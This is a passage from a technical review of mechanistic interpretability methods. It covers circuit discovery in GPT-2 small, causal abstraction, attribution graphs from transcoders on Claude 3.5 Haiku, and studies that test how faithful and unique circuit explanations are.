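*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with only 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

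Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them. A simple algorithm could complete these sentences correctly by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left.

They looked for the circuit by starting at the output and working backwards. At each step they used path patching, which changes what one head sends to a particular later component without changing its other effects. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so they contained no information about a repeated name. The search turned up 26 heads in seven groups:

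| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", find the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | At the second "John", use that copied information to locate the first |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", collect these signals and turn the name movers away from "John" |
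| Name mover | At the final "to", find the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Find the same name but lower its score |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support the individual descriptions. For instance, Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover head would output if it drew information from only one name. That name was among its top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

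They also found that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name, but hardly anything about which name it is. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8 percent of that drop. A token attribution might correctly give high scores to "Mary" and to both occurrences of "John", but it could not show that the model uses a pointer to a position, because the pointer isn't in the prompt.

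### Validating the name circuit

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information needed for the task. They then applied three criteria to the circuit.

The first criterion, faithfulness, requires the circuit to perform as well as the full model. The circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. But knocking out all the name movers at once revealed a weakness in this test. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the backup name movers took over. A circuit can therefore match the model's output while missing components that would do the same job.

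Their second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit C and the full model M to stay similar after losing the same set of heads K:

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|\ \text{should be small}$$

where F is the average logit difference. The circuit did well when K was a random set of its heads or one of the groups in the table. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's original score. So the circuit leaves out a lot of what the model can do when some of its parts fail.

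The third criterion, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. Every head in the circuit contributed at least 1 percent of the original score in some setting. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit was clearly less complete when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them, so the circuit that better matched the model's output was the worse explanation.

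The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model detects a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should make it favor the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model favored the wrong name from 0.7 to 23 percent, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and later researchers found that the circuit fails to account for the model's errors. The circuit also describes only the attention heads. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, and Wang and colleagues do not explain what those MLPs contribute.

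### Causal abstraction

Wang and colleagues found the parts first and then described what each one does. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start with a proposed algorithm. They match its intermediate values to places in the network, then check whether changing a value in the network has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm.

One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S₁ = x + y, represents S₁ in the activations at some location L₁, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3), where it outputs 6, and on (4, 5, 6), where it outputs 15. They then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite L₁ with the activations from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 4 + 5 from the second input to 3 from the first and outputs 12.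 If the output stays at 6, the network doesn't use L₁. If it changes to 15, L₁ probably holds the whole total.

An output of 12 is good evidence, but it does not settle the matter. A network that stored y + z at L₁ would also output 12 after this swap, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Changing the second input to (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses. A network that stores x + y would still output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, but one that stores y + z would output 1 + 5 + 9 = 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs a and a′:

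$$C^{S_1\leftarrow a'}(a)=N^{L_1\leftarrow a'}(a)$$

The left side is the algorithm's output on a when S₁ is set to its value on a′. The right side is the network's output on a when L₁ is set to its activations on a′.

Token scores don't distinguish these networks. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns scores of 1, 2 and 3 to the inputs 1, 2 and 3, whichever pair the network adds first. Scoring the internal values doesn't solve the problem either. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by storing 3 + 4 in one place and 5 + 2 in another. Both stored values get a score of 7, though they depend on different inputs.

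Swaps can also show that a network does not use some of the information it contains. In another example from the same paper, one location perfectly encodes x + y, but the output comes entirely from a different location. A probe (a small classifier that reads information from activations) would find the sum at the first location, but a swap there would leave the output unchanged.

For a realistic test, Geiger and colleagues gave BERT a difficult set of inference problems about how two sentences relate logically. Their proposed algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. For each step of the algorithm and each candidate location in the model, they tried swaps between all pairs of 1,000 problems, a million swaps in total. They looked for the largest set of problems within which every swap had the predicted effect. For almost every step, they found a sizeable set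 for BERT and a much smaller one for an older type of network that had failed to learn the task.

The match was partial, so the algorithm explains BERT's behaviour only on those sets of problems. The training data may also have contributed to the match, because Geiger and colleagues had included separate examples with the correct labels for the intermediate phrases. When they left these out, BERT's accuracy fell from 88 to 55 percent. Still, BERT did not have to use the intermediate results as the algorithm does, and the other network had the same training data.

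*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) later extended the method to intermediate values that a network spreads over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allowed for partial matches, which it measured by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts.

### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that takes one prompt and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to the output. The method can start without the good contrast between prompts that activation patching requires or the candidate algorithm that causal abstraction requires.

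The features come from a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the model's MLPs using a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This sparsity makes it more likely that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

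$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the model's activations at layer ℓ, and $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each feature in that layer is. JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The second formula adds up the contributions from features in layer ℓ and all earlier layers to give $\hat y^{\ell}$, the transcoder's imitation of the MLP's output. Training adjusts the matrices W to make this imitation accurate while keeping the number of active features low. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.

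Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. They also freeze the attention weights and a rescaling step at their values in the original model. The corrected version, called a local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

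The nodes of the attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of s and $w_{s\to t}$ is its weight on t. If a "Dallas" feature had an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.6 on a "Texas" feature, for example, it would contribute 3. All the contributions to a feature simply add up, since the method has frozen or replaced everything that would make them interact. This avoids the problem of dividing credit between words such as "capital" and "Dallas" that work only together. The interactions now occur at the features' thresholds, where the graph can display them as steps.

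Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the less influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones.

Freezing attention can remove the most interesting part of the explanation, leaving a graph that provides little more than a token attribution would. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph traces the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B, without explaining how the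 model identified 1945 as correct.

### Changing Texas to California

The graph for the Dallas prompt suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. After labeling and grouping the features, Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that prompt the model to name a capital. The model then named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model named things that weren't capitals.

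They then ran the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The experiment changed the model's representation of the state but left "Dallas" in the prompt. A model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should not respond to that change, let alone produce the new state's capital. The experiment is therefore good evidence of an intermediate step that no score for "Dallas" could reveal. Replacing the word "Dallas" with "Oakland" would be much weaker evidence, because a model that had memorised a capital for each city would also switch to "Sacramento".

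The California replacement doesn't show how much the original answer depended on that step. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and an artificially strong California signal could override both routes. Lindsey and colleagues tried other replacements, and some that weren't US states needed a stronger signal to change the answer.

The graph for 36 + 59 is more surprising than the path through Texas, which most people would have guessed. Claude 3.5 Haiku computed in parallel that the sum was around 92 and that it ended in 5, then combined these to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have added 6 to 6 and answered 92.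 The two calculations seem to be separate, but the account of how they combine is only approximate.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. In their main example, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model represented possible rhymes before it began the line, rather than finding one only at the end.

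The interventions supported this reading. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording in the middle of the line to suit "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues also took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it while suppressing both planned words. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write the whole line. The line ended with the chosen word 70 percent of the time, often with earlier wording that led sensibly to it. For a poem that began with moonlight, the "green" version was "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

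A token attribution for "like" could give the line break a high score, but it could not show that the activations there represented "rabbit", because that word was not in the prompt and the model had not yet written it. A later method that turns activations into text also produced text describing a plan to end with "rabbit".

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding an intention. The model represents a future word and chooses earlier words that lead to it. But by Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome only if, were that outcome guaranteed, some alternative would be just as good for the agent. Explaining these results doesn't require assuming that the model values the rhyme. The model might predict the ending and then select words it has learned tend to come before "rabbit".

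Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

### The graph describes a substitute

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the main objection to circuit tracing. An attribution graph explains a substitute for the model, so it explains the original only if the substitute works the same way. A transcoder learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, but it could do so through a different mechanism.

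The replacement model isn't even very good at reproducing the original's outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a small 18-layer research model, deliberately leaving out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident. Without error terms or frozen attention, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only 50 percent of prompts. Including easy prompts would presumably have raised the figure. But the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that gave the Dallas result, had a larger reconstruction error (21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the small model), so there is no reason to expect better agreement on that model.

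The error terms remove the disagreement on any one prompt, but only by adding whatever the transcoder missed. They can also dominate the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model had refused.

The best reply to the objection is that the original model gives the answers in the intervention experiments. Šekrst and Geld accept this for the Dallas case, where the features come from the transcoder but Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the graph had badly misdescribed the original model, the graph's predictions would probably have failed. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the interventions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the manipulated features still belong to the substitute.

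The details of an attribution graph seem more doubtful than its main steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The differences grew considerably over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. In a separate test, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the original. A graph can therefore be a good guide to which features matter and still be wrong about a long chain of steps.

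The method also guarantees some of the apparent confirmation. To change a feature, Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Features before that layer have to respond as the graph predicts, so their response isn't evidence. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, and they often push features well outside their normal range. These choices make it easier to show that a mechanism exists than to measure how much the model normally relies on it.

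Cross-layer transcoders can also simplify a process in a misleading way. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for a question about Copenhagen, one from a cross-layer transcoder and one from separate transcoders for each layer. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph compressed the repeated Copenhagen features into a single step, which made it easier to read but hid that interaction. If the interaction also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

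Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples aren't typical. The Dallas and rhyme experiments show that these mechanisms can exist in a language model, but not that researchers could find the mechanism behind any given output.

### How good are transcoders in 2026?

Newer replacement models score higher, but on different tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. But the prompts came from the tasks under study, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and excluded the easy cases. The paper concludes from the high figure that a missing circuit can't be due to a poor transcoder. Agreement on outputs doesn't establish this, since the transcoder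 may reach the same outputs in a different way.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for training cross-layer transcoders and reports results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The graphs have a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that about 80 percent of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through features without going through error terms. Their completeness score, which also gives credit for partly explained paths, is about 0.95. An example graph from Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.61 and 0.80 on these measures, though for a different model and prompt. The newer graphs leave less unexplained, but the method still freezes attention. Draye and colleagues trained for accurate reconstruction as a stand-in for the replacement score because training on that score directly gave unstable results.

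Replacing a whole model remains much harder than replacing a few layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced its late layers, but its performance dropped when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

The most troubling results come from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many of the features were near copies of individual neurons, the units that make up the original MLPs. These "neuron features" were a minority of all features but accounted for about half of the feature activity in late layers, and more in some models.

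Neuron features also accounted for most of the transcoder's resemblance to the real MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the two respond to very small changes in their input, and found that they agreed mainly where neuron features were involved. The other features varied more between training runs. In one comparison of transcoders with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 features reappeared when the researchers retrained from a different random start, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared.

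A feature that appears in one training run and not in the next may reflect the transcoder more than the model. The findings don't show that the other features are meaningless, and transcoders were much better than neurons at representing specific two-word phrases, for example. The findings also don't overturn the Dallas result, since Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't study the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the "California" features did change that model's answer in the predicted way. But the findings do make it risky to trust a feature in a graph if nobody has tested that feature by intervention.

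A convincing label is not enough to show that a feature affects the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that feature-finding networks can score almost as well on several common tests when their features barely move from their random starting directions. The paper ranks claims about features by strength, and says the strongest require researchers to intervene on a feature and measure the change in behaviour. Barez and colleagues still list how faithfully substitutes match what they replace among the field's open problems.

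Researchers can depend less on a substitute by building graphs from the original model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a simple correction to their combined output. Their replacement models matched the original's predicted probabilities better than transcoders did, but were worse at reconstructing the MLPs' outputs. Intervening on a neuron changes a part that certainly belongs to the model, which would answer Šekrst and Geld's remaining objection. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher who changes one may be less sure what the change means. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but noticeably harder when less active.

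## Tests that circuit explanations pass and fail

People who think token attributions leave out too much usually ask for a description of the model's internal steps, and the most common kind is a circuit. But a circuit is also a simplification, and it can fail in much the same ways as token attributions. It may match the model only on the examples tested, or do no better than another explanation that describes a different computation.

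### Reproducing the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small nearly always picks the right name to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A circuit that always picked the right name would therefore match it on nearly every prompt. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also match the model when it picks the wrong name, which happened on 884 of their 100,000 test prompts. They measured agreement separately for the two cases:

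$$A_{\mathrm{ok}}=\Pr[\hat y_C=\hat y_M \mid M\text{ is right}],\qquad A_{\mathrm{err}}=\Pr[\hat y_C=\hat y_M \mid M\text{ is wrong}]$$

Here $\hat y_M$ is the name with the higher logit in the full model, and $\hat y_C$ is the name with the higher logit in the circuit. Because there are only two names, a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors has given the correct answer.

The tests covered the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, along with circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections that barely affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains a mask that keeps only a few connections. Each circuit ran with the model's other activations replaced by either averages or activations from another prompt.

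| Circuit | Averages: model right (%) | Averages: model wrong (%) | Other prompt: model right (%) | Other prompt: model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

*Agreement between each circuit and GPT-2 small, from Zhang and colleagues.*

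With averages, the circuits agreed with 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the model's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. The usual average score did not reveal this gap, as the hand-found circuit scored 0.956 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The automated methods' objective was to match the model's full output, including its mistakes.

The gap appeared even when the methods had many errors to learn from. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a small version of Gemma got 38 percent of the discovery examples wrong. A circuit with 1 percent of that model's connections reproduced 80.3 percent of its correct answers and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. The gap may partly arise because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, several of the gaps on the science questions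 shrank, but a gap remained for every circuit on the name task. Not every circuit showed the gap, however. On a task about completing Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 percent of the errors and 65.6 percent of the correct answers.

They then looked for what the circuit found by hand was missing. That circuit uses each head only at certain token positions, so they searched 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one position, and kept 63. The search rewarded agreement on errors and penalised any large loss of agreement on correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent.

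Random additions of the same kind reached 41.3 percent at best, so the circuit's larger size alone does not explain its closer match to the model. A stronger general preference for the repeated name does not explain it either, because adding a constant bias towards that name, with the same loss of correct answers, reached only 20.4 percent. The restored heads evidently carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

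Some of that information comes from the object in the sentence. In prompts such as "gave a bone to", the restored heads pass this information to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the model away from the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues substituted information from the word "snack" inside the circuit without changing the prompt, which corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they repeated the substitution with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Some early heads also have a smaller influence, changing how the model represents the correct name so that the name movers retrieve it less strongly.

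The object John gives away doesn't affect the right answer, so a person describing the task would leave it out, as the original circuit did. A token attribution might have pointed to "bone" sooner, because it scores every word in the prompt against the model's actual answer, even when that answer is wrong. A circuit that outputs the right name can't explain why the model gave the wrong one. The attribution still wouldn't show how the word interfered with the S-inhibition heads.

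### Thousands of perfect explanations for one network

Even if a circuit reproduced every error, other circuits might too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation meeting the field's standards. They used networks small enough to check very large numbers of candidate explanations.

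The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR in many ways, including "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-2 small. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These averaged about 536 interpretations each, meaning ways of assigning logical operations to neurons that fitted their activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and used interchange tests to look for it in the network, as in causal abstraction. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed every test, and the researchers found 159 perfect mappings between the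 algorithms' steps and the network's neurons.

As the networks' hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

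These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits that differ by one neuron count as two. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of noise in the training data, so there is little behaviour to test circuits against. A language model has far more behaviour to test, but also far more components. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who expects it to vanish should show why. They did find 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

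One network can have many incompatible circuit explanations, even though the researcher can see everything inside it. Token attributions have a different weakness, since very different models can share the same scores.

### When the mapping can be anything

Interchange tests depend on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues originally looked for each variable at a particular place in the network, while later methods search for a mapping automatically. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, it can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

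The test can be applied to the raw inputs of the network that adds x, y and z, before the network has added anything. One hypothesis is that this location stores x + y. To swap that value between the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9), the mapping reads a sum of 9 from the second, keeps z = 3 from the first, and writes back (4, 5, 3). The network then outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. A mapping for y + z would read 14 from the second input, keep x = 1 from the first, and write back (1, 5, 9), giving the predicted output of 15. This pair of inputs could previously distinguish the two hypotheses, but now both pass because the mapping does the adding.

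The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can in general produce explanations even for networks with random weights. Allowing only simple mappings helps when the proposed step is too complicated for such a mapping to carry out, but it doesn't help in the addition example, because adding two numbers is a simple linear operation. A high score on an interchange test is therefore better evidence when the researcher also reports how flexible the mapping was and whether the same kind of mapping could succeed at a place where the network can't yet have computed the value.

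### Reasonable analysts, different circuits

Researchers studying a language model can't enumerate every circuit, so they choose settings, run a discovery method and report what it returns. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the report would change under other settings a competent analyst could defend.

The study used GPT-2 small and the name task again. It varied seven things, including the discovery objective, the way of ablating components, the measure of success and the sample of prompts, and took every option from a published implementation. One of the objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. In the rest, no circuit met the rule for choosing its size. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their edges, which are the connections between components. (This counts shared edges as a fraction of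 all the edges in either circuit.)

Circuits with different edges might still support the same conclusion, so Mahale wrote a program that turned each one into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's documentation rules. The main version says which part of the network dominates (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or widely distributed. The chance that two circuits lead to different statements is

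$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where N is the number of circuits and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement c. F came to 73.2 percent. The most common statement described a widely distributed circuit dominated by early layers, and 41.1 percent of the circuits supported it. The runner-up, with 28.5 percent, described a sparse circuit dominated by late layers.

Fixing the measure of success reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but 59.4 percent of pairs still disagreed. Disagreement fell much further, to 27.1 percent, when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement. Random sets of edges of equal size disagreed more often, in 38.2 percent of pairs, so the discovered circuits do contain some information about where the computation happens.

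The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the mechanism is. Even then, "early" and "late" can be compatible answers. The hand-found circuit has heads in lower layers that detect the repeated name and heads in upper layers that copy the other one, so a small circuit and a large one could each emphasise a different part of the same mechanism. But a reader who saw only one of the filed statements couldn't know that. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, a model from another family.

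### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a more reassuring interpretation of circuits that barely overlap. In their copying task, the model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a natural mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

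The circuits passed several basic tests. Each outperformed 100 random edge sets of the same size, and removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero or almost zero. Circuits from different frequency bands also had different edges, which a researcher might take as evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared, then added the edges found for only one band and measured how much accuracy improved on every band. The average improvement on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as on the band the edges came from. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' improvement over the shared edges. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits. In the largest model,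 only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has redundant routes and that ACDC's pruning keeps an arbitrary subset of them.

On that view, Mahale's disagreements might only reflect which of many interchangeable circuits an analyst happened to draw. Mahale considers this the strongest objection to the study but rejects it. Two circuits agreed about 60 percent of the time on whether an example came out right or wrong, but nearly all of that agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each circuit was right. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

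The two studies do conflict here. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples in the four larger models, and treat this as support for a shared mechanism. But those circuits were right about 88 to 96 percent of the time. Two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the raw agreement adds little evidence for a shared mechanism.

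They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the swapped activation as reliably as when both prompts came from the same band. But the swaps that worked best were in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer, so they are weaker evidence about the steps that produced it. The transfer of edges between bands is better evidence because it shows that parts found with rare words help with common ones.

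Both conclusions may hold for the circuits each study examined. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and used circuits that mostly retained the model's accuracy. Mahale combined many methods, and a third of the circuits had only ten edges. The smallest were right about half the time, so there is no reason to expect them to be interchangeable. But differences in quality don't easily explain why kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were about 95 percent accurate. Two circuits that both reproduced the model's errors would make the same mistakes. Mahale's circuits don't, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found.

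Scoring rules can hide such differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any of its connections is in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues applied this rule to the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those connections.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. With thousands of places to check, some will appear to respond by chance unless the analyst corrects for the number of comparisons.

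One test of an explanation method is to apply it to a language model with randomised weights. If the explanation looks just as convincing, it can't be evidence of anything the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2018 on saliency maps, the image version of token attributions, and found that the maps could still look plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects later reports of similar failures for probes, feature-finding networks and circuits in toy networks.

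The paper's own experiments are about probes. One set of probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive, and beat random guessing at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the probes on the real model did not do significantly better at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better on the real model only in the middle layers.

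A random network can pass along information that was already in its input. The word "superb" remains distinguishable from "dull" after a series of random calculations, and a probe can learn to use the difference. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model computed it. Comparing trained layers with random ones can help separate the two cases. When probes were used to predict the location of named places in Pythia-160m, the word embeddings already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the end, whereas the trained layers preserved or slightly improved it.

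The paper turns the comparison into a statistical test:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the explanation's score on the real model, $T_b$ is the score on random copy b, and B is the number of copies. Twenty copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, if none of them scores as well as the real model. Comparing a circuit with random sets of edges, as Mahale and Bayat Makou and colleagues did, is a different check. It shows that the choice of edges matters in the trained model, but not that the method would come up empty on an untrained one.

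### Networks with a known mechanism

Randomising a network tests a method for false alarms. To find out whether the method returns the right answer, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

If a circuit is the set of nodes kept, with the others set to 0, then keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out the complete description and leaves two incomplete ones, with no way to choose between them. Intervening directly on A and B does distinguish the circuits. When X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the real output to 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which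 leaves the circuit with both.

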